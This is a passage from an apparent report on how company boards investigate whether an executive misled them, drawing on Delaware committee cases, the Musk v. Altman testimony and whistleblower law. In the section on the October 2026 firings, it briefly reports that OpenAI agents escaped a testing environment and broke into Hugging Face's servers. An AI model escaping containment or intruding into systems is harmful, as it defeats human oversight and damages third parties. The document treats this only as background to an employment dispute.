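The SLCs at Baker Hughes and Carvana both met lawyers for the shareholders who were suing to hear their theories of the case. In an internal inquiry, the investigators can start by asking the complainant what the executive said, who else heard it and where the records are. They then give each alleged statement its own entry and answer the same questions about it:

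1. What did the executive say, in what words, and when?
2. Who heard or read it, and did it reach a director?
3. What was true at the time?
4. What did the executive know then, and what did they learn later?
5. Did the statement matter to something the board was deciding or overseeing?
6. What innocent explanation fits the evidence?

When the allegation concerns an omission, the investigators ask what the executive left out and when a director would have expected to hear it. They should list possible innocent explanations at the start, while they can still look for evidence that would confirm or rule out each one.

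A committee should examine the less serious allegations as well as the gravest one. In the Carvana ruling, McCormick quoted a warning from an earlier decision that a committee may cast doubt on its whole investigation by completely ignoring the less serious allegations. A minor false statement may also be easier to prove, and may show what the executive knew about a more serious one. The Baker Hughes committee even examined the chief executive's conduct as an officer, although, as Will noted, the shareholders had made no claim against him in that role.

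### Collecting the documents

Lawyers collect documents from "custodians", the named people whose email, messages and files they search. The Carvana committee had 18 custodians, and its lawyers negotiated the scope of the search with the shareholders' lawyers. An internal committee could similarly let both the complainant and the executive suggest search terms and custodians.

Investigators should collect records from the executive, any assistant who sends messages for the executive, everyone who heard the disputed statement, and the people who knew the relevant facts. Board papers show what directors were told, but investigators need the underlying records, such as a test log or a contract, to find out whether it was true.

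The Carvana shareholders complained that the committee had not collected some people's text messages, including those of the two controlling shareholders. McCormick held that this gap did not undermine the search, which also covered email, Slack messages and other people's texts. But that case concerned the price and timing of a share sale that several investors had negotiated and the board had discussed at a series of meetings. An executive may give a false assurance in one private message, so a committee investigating candor has much less excuse for skipping texts.

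A screenshot of an executive's message is better evidence than someone's memory of it, but the person who took the screenshot chose which part of the conversation to include. Investigators should find the full exchange in the company's systems or on another participant's phone.

### Interviewing from the edge inward

After the complainant's first interview, the investigators should usually start with people who have little at stake and work toward the executive. Staff who scheduled a safety review or kept its records can establish the basic facts, and most of them have no reason to take sides. The investigators should then interview the people who heard the disputed statement, then the executive's closest colleagues, and finally the executive. By then they know enough to recognize an incomplete answer. Word may spread between interviews, so they should schedule them close together.

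Interviewers should keep asking witnesses how they know what they are saying, because many people will sincerely report as fact something a colleague told them. Later evidence may contradict an early witness, which is a good reason to interview that witness again. The SLC at ART.com, an online art seller, interviewed two of its nine witnesses twice, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Chodniewicz v. ART.com* (2026). It also interviewed a manager at Walmart, the buyer in the disputed sale, who could describe the deal from the other side.

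Some witnesses will refuse to answer some questions. One Baker Hughes director, nominated by majority owner General Electric, would not discuss GE's internal deliberations but answered everything else, and the committee recorded his refusal. A refusal does not prove anything, but the findings should identify the gap it leaves in the evidence.

Committee members should tell the executive nothing about how the interviews are going. Gregory Ebel, the only member of the Baker Hughes committee, emailed the chief executive, who was a defendant, that an interview with a named manager had produced a "good outcome". After hearing lawyers cross-examine Ebel about the email, Will accepted that he meant only that the video call had gone ahead despite Italy's pandemic lockdown, but she thought he had no reason to mention it. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld her decision. In an inquiry into candor, the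 executive would have learned from the same email who was giving evidence.

Investigators should begin the executive's interview with open questions, so that they hear the executive's account before showing the evidence. They should then present the documents and the substance of what witnesses said, and allow a few days for a written reply. If the executive names another witness or points to a missing record, the investigators should follow up before reaching a conclusion. OpenAI's 2023 board skipped this stage, and WilmerHale criticized it for that.

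Finally, the committee records a finding on each statement. It may conclude that the executive knowingly misled someone, that the statement was wrong but honest, that the evidence does not support the allegation, or that it cannot tell. An inconclusive finding does not exonerate the executive, and the committee should explain what evidence would have settled the matter.

### The disputed claim about GPT-4 Turbo

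One allegation from the *Musk v. Altman* trial is specific enough to test with these questions. It is about GPT-4 Turbo and OpenAI's deployment safety board (DSB).

In recorded testimony, Mira Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). That account identifies the model only as "one of OpenAI's GPT models", but the details match the passage about GPT-4 Turbo in Sutskever's memo. Murati is a first-hand witness to what Altman told her, but she was an officer, so her testimony does not show that he said the same thing to a director.

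Whether the statement was true depends on what the lawyers had decided. Murati said she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and according to a summary by AI Directory, his account did not match Altman's. This is good reason to doubt Altman's statement, but it is second-hand evidence of what Kwon thought. An investigator would need to hear from Kwon directly and read his messages to Altman and Murati.

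It is also unclear whether the model went through the review. According to AI Directory, Murati said she made sure that it did. But The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked his expert witness, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review. Murati's reported account is better evidence than a lawyer's assumption. Sutskever conceded that he did not know. The DSB's records should show whether and when it reviewed the model.

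What Altman knew is harder to establish. If Kwon had told him that the model needed a review, Altman lied to Murati. If the two had never discussed it, Altman invented a legal opinion or repeated one without checking. If Kwon had said something ambiguous, Altman may have made an honest mistake. At trial, Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice. He also denied trying to deceive the board. An investigator should first ask Altman what Kwon had told him, because neither answer covers that.

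The statement could matter to directors if they relied on the DSB as a check on releases. Delaware's materiality test does not require proof that the outcome would have changed, so the statement could be material even if Murati corrected the problem in time. But the directors would have to show how it affected what they knew or were overseeing. Murati described her criticism as "completely management related" and said she wanted Altman to stop undermining her ability to do her job, so she did not present the episode mainly as a safety complaint.

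Several innocent explanations are worth testing. Kwon may have said that no law required a review, and Altman may have understood him to mean that company policy did not require one either. Kwon may have changed his mind between the two conversations. Or one of them may have thought of GPT-4 Turbo as a version of GPT-4 and assumed that an earlier review covered it. The messages from those days would probably rule out at least some of these.

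On the public evidence, a fair entry in the committee's findings might read:

> Altman probably told Murati that the legal department had exempted the model from review. The statement was probably inaccurate, subject to Kwon's account. The model probably went through the review, subject to the DSB's records. We cannot determine whether Altman knew the statement was inaccurate, and we have no evidence that he repeated it to a director.

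This is less dramatic than the memo's heading for the episode, which accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. But the directors would still know that a senior colleague had credibly disputed a statement about a safety procedure, and which records could resolve the dispute.

### How certain the committee should be

A standard of proof is how sure a decision maker must be before treating an allegation as true. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Most civil cases use the "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Some civil claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, which means highly probable. Delaware law does not require a board to use any of these when deciding whether its chief executive misled it, so the committee should choose a standard at the start and state it in its findings.

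"More likely than not" is the best standard of proof for most facts. Under a stricter standard, a committee could believe that the chief executive probably gave the board false information and still have to report the allegation as unproven. The directors would then continue to rely on someone they had good reason to doubt. The argument for a stricter standard is that a finding of deliberate dishonesty can end a career. A committee can allow for this by looking for a revealing document or another first-hand witness before it concludes that the executive knew a statement was false.

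The committee also has to apply the standard to the whole conclusion. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that an executive made a statement, 70 percent sure that the statement was false if they made it, and 70 percent sure that they knew it was false if both of those are true. Each step meets the standard, but the probability that the executive knowingly made a false statement is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

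The ART.com case shows how much the standard a court applies can affect the result. Two founders challenged the company's $40 million sale of most of its assets to Walmart, and an SLC of two new directors recommended ending their suit. In December 2021 a judge refused to end it without a trial, because the founders had raised a genuine factual dispute about whether the SLC's investigation was reasonable. After a six-day trial in 2024, a different judge weighed the evidence and found the same investigation reasonable. The California Court of Appeal affirmed in May 2026, asking only whether substantial evidence supported his findings.

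### Why five complaints may amount to one witness

Sutskever testified that he had tried to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". This is a sensible way to show a pattern if the pieces come from different sources, because one person's mistake or grudge can affect every piece that person supplies.

Five independent complaints are much stronger evidence than five that repeat one person's account, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a committee initially sees a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an executive habitually misleads people. Suppose also that a complaint is three times as likely to arise if the executive does this as if the executive does not. Five independent complaints multiply the odds by three five times, to 243 to 4, or about 98 percent. If all five repeat one person's account, the committee should multiply only once, which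 gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. Real complaints usually fall between these extremes, because witnesses who talk to each other may also have seen some things for themselves.

Much of Sutskever's memo came close to relying on a single source, Murati. She had supplied most or all of its screenshots, including every one in the passage about the DSB, and Sutskever never asked Kwon about that episode. He also repeated what Murati had told him about how Greg Brockman left an earlier job, without checking it with Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me," and added that he had "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

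Murati's evidence may still be accurate. She later testified under oath about some of the same matters, and the directors could have checked the screenshots. Sutskever also had first-hand knowledge of other episodes, including what Altman had told him about how the company would be run. But it would be a mistake to count him and Murati as two witnesses to conversations that only she had heard.

A committee can avoid this by tracing each belief to the person who saw or heard the event, or to the original document. Tracing also helps with testimony from the trial. According to DW, Molo confronted Altman with seven former OpenAI officials who had said he was not trustworthy. A committee would need to know how many of them were describing their own dealings with him.

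One witness may have both first-hand and second-hand knowledge. Tasha McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. She can give first-hand evidence of what Altman told the board, but the committee should question the senior leaders themselves about their worries.

The allegation that Altman didn't tell the board about ChatGPT's release beforehand has a stronger basis, because Helen Toner and Shivon Zilis were both directors in November 2022 and each could say from her own experience whether he had told her. The board's emails and minutes could confirm the allegation. The board would still have to judge whether the omission mattered.

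### What courts have accepted as thorough

Companies often defend an investigation by citing its size. The table compares four SLC investigations with the WilmerHale review, using figures from the rulings by Will, McCormick and the California Court of Appeal, and from OpenAI's published summary.

| Investigation | Documents | Interviews | Duration | Report | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
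| Baker Hughes | More than 110,000 | 22 | 9 months | 320 pages | Accepted |
| Carvana | About 100,000 pages | 16 | 7 months | 170 pages | Accepted |
| Coinbase | About 60,000 | 21 | 10 months | 332 pages | Rejected over one member's independence |
| ART.com | About 200,000 emails, plus company records | 11, with 9 people | About 6 months | 46 pages | Accepted after a trial |
| WilmerHale review | More than 30,000 | "Dozens" | 3 months | Only a summary published | No ruling |

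The WilmerHale review was the shortest and covered the fewest documents, though perhaps not the fewest people. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the investigations, however. Some count documents and others count pages or emails, and the Carvana opinion uses both "documents" and "pages" for the same total. Only 18,000 of the Carvana documents came from custodians, and the rest included public filings, news articles and court papers. At ART.com, the lawyers gathered roughly 200,000 emails but gave the two committee members about 150 documents.

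The Coinbase committee lost even though it produced the longest report, and McCormick never decided whether its investigation was thorough. A law firm concluded on JD Supra that even an exemplary process cannot replace choosing the committee's members carefully.

Committee members do not have to attend every interview. Ebel attended 20 of the 22 Baker Hughes interviews. The Carvana members attended only seven of 16, but they also helped choose the custodians and outside witnesses, and they received draft summaries of nearly all the interviews before deciding. In an earlier Delaware case, a court accepted an investigation in which the lawyers conducted every interview alone.

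The Carvana shareholders also pointed out that the members could not remember many details when questioned later. McCormick replied that "memory is a fleeting thing" and that the written report contained the relevant facts. One member had said he would prefer someone else to serve unless his involvement was minimal. McCormick excused this too, because nothing showed that his reluctance had affected his work.

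A committee investigating candor should require more of its members. Much of the Carvana dispute was about whether a share price was fair, which a financial adviser could analyze. But when members must decide whether to believe an executive or a colleague, reading only a lawyer's summary doesn't let them see how either person responded to difficult questions. At a minimum, members should attend the interviews of the executive and the main accusers.

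The ART.com founders complained that the committee's lawyers had not followed up their document requests or insisted that Walmart produce any documents. The appeals court dismissed such complaints as "nitpicking" and agreed with the trial judge that the committee's investigation compared well with those Delaware courts had approved. The ruling offers other boards little reassurance, because the court's more basic reason was that the founders had barely engaged with the trial evidence, and because California's rules prohibit lawyers from citing the unpublished opinion as precedent. Based on the recent cases, Financier Worldwide more cautiously advises committees to document their consideration of every allegation, even minor ones.

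Courts have been much less forgiving when a committee avoids the main issue. In *Sutherland v. Sutherland* (2008), a one-person committee's report left out suspicious payments that were exactly what the shareholder had complained about and were the largest identified payments to any individual defendant, yet it included similar evidence that helped the defendants. The shareholder learned of the payments only after winning a court order for more documents. The committee member had also failed to record several of the most important interview answers. The court refused to accept that he had investigated in good faith. In a 2020 case involving WeWork, the office-rental company, the court found an investigation unreasonable because the committee had not examined the factual allegations and gave no opinion on their merits.

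Will called the Baker Hughes report's omission of the advisers' ties to GE "unfortunate" but not fatal. The committee had asked witnesses about those ties and had voluntarily given the shareholders its interview notes. The ties were also only one factor in whether the deal was fair, whereas the payments in *Sutherland* were central to the complaint.

The most informative figures about an inquiry into candor would be how many alleged statements the investigators examined, how many led to a finding, and how many of those findings rest on a first-hand witness or an original document. OpenAI could have published these figures for the WilmerHale review without identifying any witness.

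## Protecting witnesses who speak about a powerful executive

Witnesses may stay silent or leave out details that would identify them when an executive controls their jobs, pay and shares. American law protects only some of them, so the board has to provide much of the protection itself.

### What a witness can lose

Sutskever feared that Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear" if he learned of them, and testified that he also worried about his memo leaking. These fears do not prove that Altman would have interfered. But an ordinary employee with the same evidence would have had more to fear than Sutskever, who was a co-founder, a director and the chief scientist.

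Dismissal is the most obvious risk. Most American employees work "at will", which means a company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not prohibit, and a prohibited reason is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

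Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said that the human resources department gave him an official warning for sending the board a memo about the company's security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He also said that the company questioned him before his dismissal about his team's loyalty and his activity during the board crisis. OpenAI's reported reason for firing him was an alleged leak of confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. If his account of the warning is accurate, OpenAI disciplined an employee for informing the people who oversee its management, which is a problem even if he also leaked information.

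A witness can also lose money without losing a job. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, and employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. An executive who controls those sales can hurt a witness by excluding them from a sale.

Exclusion from meetings and projects is harder to document, so investigators need to ask the people who were there. According to Sutskever's memo, another employee, Diane Yoon, attended some of Murati's meetings with Altman, but Sutskever testified that he never spoke to Yoon about the retaliation the memo alleged.

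Finally, a witness may face exposure in a lawsuit years later. In *Musk v. Altman*, the memo became an exhibit, and lawyers questioned Sutskever about its screenshots, which included Murati's written feedback on Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman that Sutskever thought she had supplied. Murati had provided the material for a few directors, but two years later anyone could read about it in a transcript. Musk's lawyer also pressed Sutskever on the value of his OpenAI shares, arguing that a financial interest could bias him.

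### The Upjohn warning

The lawyer should begin each interview by explaining whom they represent. This explanation is called an Upjohn warning, after *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, a 1981 US Supreme Court case. Upjohn, a drug company, had asked its lawyers to investigate payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the employees' answers. The court held that attorney-client privilege could cover what employees at any level told the company's lawyers, not only what senior management said. It also held that the privilege protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, so an employee who tells a lawyer about a falsified test can still tell a regulator about the test.

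The privilege normally belongs to the company, so a witness who thinks the friendly lawyer across the table is *their* lawyer may make a serious mistake. A committee's lawyers could use a warning like this:

> We represent the company, acting through a special committee of its board. We do not represent you or [the executive]. This conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company, which can disclose what you tell us without your permission. To protect the privilege, we ask you to keep this conversation confidential. You may still talk to your own lawyer, and you may report facts to any government agency without telling us or asking us first. Nobody may punish you for answering honestly. If anyone tries, you can call this number, which reaches the committee and not management.

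The last two sentences add to the standard warning. Without them, a nervous witness hears mainly that the lawyer is on someone else's side and that the company can publish the answers.

The lawyers should record that they gave the warning and that the witness understood it. In *United States v. Ruehle* (2009), the former finance chief of Broadcom, a chipmaker, tried to keep prosecutors from using what he had told the company's law firm, which was also representing him personally in related lawsuits. The firm's lawyers said they had warned him, but the trial judge did not accept that they had given an adequate warning, partly because their notes did not record one. A federal appeals court let prosecutors use the statements anyway, because Ruehle knew the lawyers would pass the information to Broadcom's auditors.

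### What investigators can promise about confidentiality

No investigator can honestly promise that a witness's account will stay secret. A court may order the company to produce it, or the board may decide to give it to a regulator. Fairness also limits secrecy, because the executive must know enough about an allegation to answer it.

Sometimes the content of a witness's account is enough to identify them. Any useful question to Altman about what he had told Murati about the legal department's view would probably have revealed who had described the conversation. Replacing her name with "Witness 4" in the report would have hidden her identity from casual readers but not from Altman.

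Investigators can still make narrower promises that they can keep. They can promise to share the witness's name only with the committee and its lawyers, and to warn the witness before asking the executive about an allegation that could identify them. They can also promise to tell the witness if a court or regulator demands the interview notes, where the law allows it. If another source, such as a calendar entry or a company message, supports the same fact, they can question the executive about that source without mentioning the witness.

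A company also cannot demand unlimited silence from witnesses. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a form that witnesses in its internal investigations had to sign. The form warned that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter outside the company without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped someone from reporting to the agency, but it found that the wording alone could discourage people from doing so. Federal labor law also protects many nonsupervisory employees when they discuss working conditions with each other, so a company should limit any request for confidentiality to the interview and have a reason for it.

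It is unclear what WilmerHale told its witnesses. Around the time the review ended in March 2024, online commentary relayed an unnamed person's claim that the investigators were not offering confidentiality. The claim is hard to check. It could mean that WilmerHale gave ordinary Upjohn warnings and correctly declined to promise secrecy, or that it offered witnesses no practical protection, which would have been a serious weakness while Altman was running the company.

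Some of that commentary also treated OpenAI's new whistleblower hotline as a sign that the review had lacked an anonymous channel, but a company can set up a permanent hotline for other reasons. OpenAI's published summary did not cover confidentiality. The company could show what witnesses were told about it by publishing the warning that WilmerHale's lawyers read to them, since a standard text would reveal nothing about the witnesses.

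### Separate lawyers and access to the notes

A witness needs their own lawyer if they may have done something wrong, if they have a dispute with the company, or if their evidence could cost them their job. Murati might have qualified on the last ground. An employee who copied confidential messages to support a complaint might also qualify. The committee should offer to pay for the lawyer, because otherwise only rich witnesses can afford good advice.

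A witness's lawyer owes loyalty to the witness even when the company pays. California's professional rules require the client's informed written consent to this arrangement and prohibit the payer from interfering. Witnesses should know who is paying. Sutskever testified that he had received no bills for his lawyers and that OpenAI was "probably" covering them. In an internal inquiry, the committee should approve the bills itself, because management could otherwise learn from an invoice who gave evidence, for how long, and perhaps about what.

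The committee should also prevent one lawyer from representing both an accuser and someone close to the executive. Sharing a lawyer saves money, but the two clients' interests may conflict, and the lawyer could learn things from one that would help the other.

Only the committee and its lawyers should see the interview notes during the inquiry. The executive should get the substance of the allegations but not the notes, and a general counsel who reports to the executive should get neither. Committee members can receive witnesses' names separately from the interview summaries, which makes an accidental disclosure less harmful. Witnesses should understand that more people may see the notes later, as happened when the Baker Hughes committee shared its notes with the shareholders.

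### What the law protects

Under Delaware law, a senior officer may be expected to warn the directors about a dishonest chief executive, but may have no statutory protection for doing so. Suppose a chief executive falsely tells the board that a new model passed an internal safety review that no law required. An employee reports the falsehood to an independent director and loses their job.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects reports to government agencies, to people with authority over the employee, and to colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but is protected even if that belief is wrong. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the report contributed to it, and the employer must then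 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The statute probably would not cover the employee in the example, because officers' duties of candor to a Delaware board come mainly from court decisions. It might if the employee reasonably believed that the company had also given the false information to investors or a state attorney general. An independent director probably counts as a person with authority over the employee. An outside lawyer working for a committee fits the wording less well, so a cautious witness would also send the complaint to a director.

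California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and comes closer. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", which they put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports of violations of SB 53 itself. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, so an employee who reported a chief executive's falsehood might be protected if the company had repeated it to the public. It is much less clear that a remark made only to the directors would count as a statement by the company.

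These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An executive assistant who saw someone write a false report would not qualify.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let those employees report anonymously and to update them every month on how the company is responding. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it need not share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it. These rules are a useful minimum for boards, but the exception does not cover an accused executive's deputy, who might pass the information on.

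The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which KBR broke, prohibits anyone, including a private company, from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation. It helps the employee in the example only if the falsehood may have affected investors, and even then it protects communication with the SEC, not with the board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report internally, but only at companies with publicly traded securities, which now include Anthropic, and only if they reasonably believe there has been a securities violation or certain kinds of fraud.

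Several laws also limit nondisclosure agreements. Section 1102.5 prohibits company rules that prevent the reports it protects. Another California law stops employers from using exit agreements to hide unlawful conduct in the workplace, and a federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or the government in order to report a suspected violation of law. All of these laws depend on suspected illegality, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement could still cover an executive's lawful but misleading account of a safety review.

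Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would partly fill the gap. It would protect employees who tell their company or the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

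The proposal was still pending in August. In September, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Even if Grassley's bill passed, the employee in the example would have to show that they reasonably believed the unreviewed model was dangerous. The bill would not protect an employee who reported that the chief executive had lied to one director about another's opinions, and in most cases neither would existing laws. A board might reasonably remove an executive over a lie like that, so directors who want to hear about it must themselves promise to protect the employees who report it.

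### OpenAI's former exit terms

OpenAI once used former employees' shares to discourage them from criticizing the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage, not the law, with making the company back down.

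That May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations unless these were mutual, and said it would remove such clauses from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

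Altman said that he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature, from April 2023, was on incorporation documents that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. Signing a long legal document does not prove that someone noticed a particular clause. But the independent directors could have read the exit papers themselves at any time. It would have been worth doing because a former employee under a lifelong ban on criticism might reasonably have wondered whether they would lose their shares by talking to WilmerHale.

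### The October 2026 firings

The most recent dispute about speaking freely at OpenAI shows how a company's treatment of a few employees can alarm their colleagues when nobody outside management can check the reasons for that treatment. The dispute did not involve a complaint that an executive had misled the board.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety team. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing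 of safety team members*).

The three replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other safety bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and denied leaking information to the press about less monitorable model designs. Each also had a separate explanation:

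- Korbak said that close contact with METR had been essential to the investigation, and that OpenAI was still developing its rules while the work went on. He had tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had coordinated with board members and top executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
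- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out, and then opened a sensitive message by accident. She reported this to the executive within minutes.

They also mentioned rumors about a shared "board-level memo", which they said nobody had ever raised with them. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that its reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Forlini reported that a security guard then took Korbak's badge and walked him out.

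OpenAI responded the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) described the investigation as internal. OpenAI denied retaliating and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publicly identify the specific violations.

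Neither account is enough to decide the matter. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct as innocent, and even well-meaning employees can break a legitimate rule. OpenAI may be unable to describe the information without revealing it, but it could have had an independent director examine the evidence and say publicly whether the researchers had seen and answered each allegation. Their complaint about the memo suggests they had not, at least on that point.

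Whistleblower law probably would not help the fired employees. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports the view of Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to those outside parties, but reserved judgment on whether the firings were right. Any contact Balesni had with directors would be a different matter, because a report to a director is internal.

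The letter's main concern was the effect on the remaining staff. Korbak and colleagues wrote that messages about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that people could no longer tell what conduct was acceptable. Wang warned that others who raised concerns could be next, "without being told why". The people alleging this effect had already left, and nobody has published a staff survey that could confirm it. It is plausible, though, because employees who cannot work out what the researchers did wrong may become more cautious even if they don't believe the researchers are innocent.

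They also wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR. That does not seem to have happened. In November OpenAI announced that METR would be one of four outside groups assessing its work from inside the company.

### What a board can do before and after the interviews

The board should first give witnesses a way to contact it that management does not control. An outside provider can run a hotline that sends complaints about the chief executive, the general counsel or their close colleagues straight to a named independent director. The hotline should not depend on company email or accounts, because the administrators of those systems usually report to management. Staff should be able to look up who receives a complaint and who does not.

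During an inquiry, no one should be able to dismiss a witness without the committee's approval. But managers can't follow this rule unless they know who the witnesses are. The committee can avoid identifying them by requiring managers to notify its lawyers before dismissing, demoting or cutting the pay of anyone in a much larger group, such as all senior staff and everyone on the teams involved. The lawyers would clear most cases within a day or two and refer those involving witnesses to the committee, without telling the manager which cases they had referred.

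Before approving a witness's dismissal, the committee should review the evidence of misconduct, find out who first proposed the dismissal, compare it with how the company treated similar conduct by others, and hear from the witness. It could borrow the test from California's whistleblower law and approve the dismissal only if there is clear and convincing evidence that the company would have dismissed the witness even if they had never given evidence.

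The board can protect witnesses' equity by having the company promise in writing that it will not cancel a witness's vested shares or exclude the witness from share sales because of anything they told the inquiry. The company could also promise that, if it dismisses a witness within a year of the interview, it will not cancel unvested shares due to vest in that year until the independent directors have reviewed the dismissal. The same document should confirm that no confidentiality or non-disparagement clause prevents current or former staff from talking to the committee.

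Retaliation can also come after the committee has finished, when the executive has kept the job and people are paying less attention. An independent director should therefore remain responsible for protecting the witnesses. After three, six and twelve months, that director's lawyers can compare the witnesses' pay, ratings and duties with those of similar colleagues and ask each witness privately how they have been treated. A witness's departure is a reason to ask questions but not proof of retaliation. Sutskever, for example, left OpenAI in May 2024, two months after the WilmerHale review ended, and testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

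Managers may object that these rules would shield people who deserve to lose their jobs. An employee who expects to be fired could complain to gain protection, and a witness who had leaked model designs could stay in the building while a committee deliberated. The risk is real, but the rules guarantee witnesses a review, not immunity. Managers could still cut off a suspected leaker's access immediately and put the person on paid leave. Dated records would usually show whether the disciplinary case began before the complaint. The committee should approve the dismissal of a witness who stole documents for personal gain or knowingly lied to investigators, even if other parts of the witness's evidence were true.

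Confidential documents will cause the hardest disputes, because evidence about an executive's candor is often confidential. A witness who gives a relevant message to the committee should be protected even if company policy prohibits copying it, but not if they send the same message to a competitor. Someone who searches an executive's whole mailbox hoping to find something falls between these cases, and the committee would have to consider how they got access, how much they took and whether they could simply have told investigators where to look.

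These measures will delay some justified dismissals by several days and take some authority from managers. A board can reasonably accept these drawbacks during an inquiry. It should be more reluctant to make the approval rule permanent, because managers of a company with valuable secrets need to be able to enforce its information policies.

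## Keeping records: notes, minutes and messages made at the time

Witnesses can forget details even when they are well protected. When Sutskever was deposed less than two years after Altman's dismissal, he could not remember when D'Angelo had asked him for screenshots or exactly what D'Angelo had said. He also did not remember exactly when the board had met, but said that someone could find out.

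Someone who writes a note on the day of a conversation has had little time to forget it. They usually don't know yet that there will be a dispute, so they have less reason to favor one side. But they may have misheard, or written down an impression ("evasive again") without the words that caused it. The most useful notes include the date, the people present and the speaker's words as closely as the writer can recall them, and keep any opinion separate. Emailing the note to a company account the same day makes it hard to claim later that the writer invented it.

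### What the federal evidence rules accept

A board committee can consider any evidence, but that evidence may later be used in court. The rules of evidence in federal courts are also a good guide to which records deserve trust.

U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* define hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts normally exclude it, partly because nobody can cross-examine a piece of paper. Several exceptions and exclusions matter for notes and minutes:

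- **Recorded recollection.** If a witness once knew something but can no longer recall it well enough to testify fully, a lawyer may read the witness's old note to the jury. The witness must have made or approved the note while the matter was fresh, and it must accurately reflect what they knew. The jury receives the note itself only if the other side offers it.
- **Business records.** A company's record is admissible if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied its contents, at or near the time. The company must have kept it in the course of regular activity and made such records routinely. The other side can still exclude it by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. Minutes that a secretary writes after every board meeting usually qualify, but one director's occasional private notes probably don't.
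- **Missing entries.** If a company regularly records a certain kind of event, the lack of an entry can be evidence that the event did not happen. An executive who claims to have warned the board about a risk will have difficulty if detailed minutes of that meeting do not mention it. If the minutes are always vague, the gap proves little.
- **An opponent's own words.** A party's statement is not hearsay when the opposing party uses it. The same applies to what a company's employees said about matters within their jobs, so work messages can be evidence against the company.

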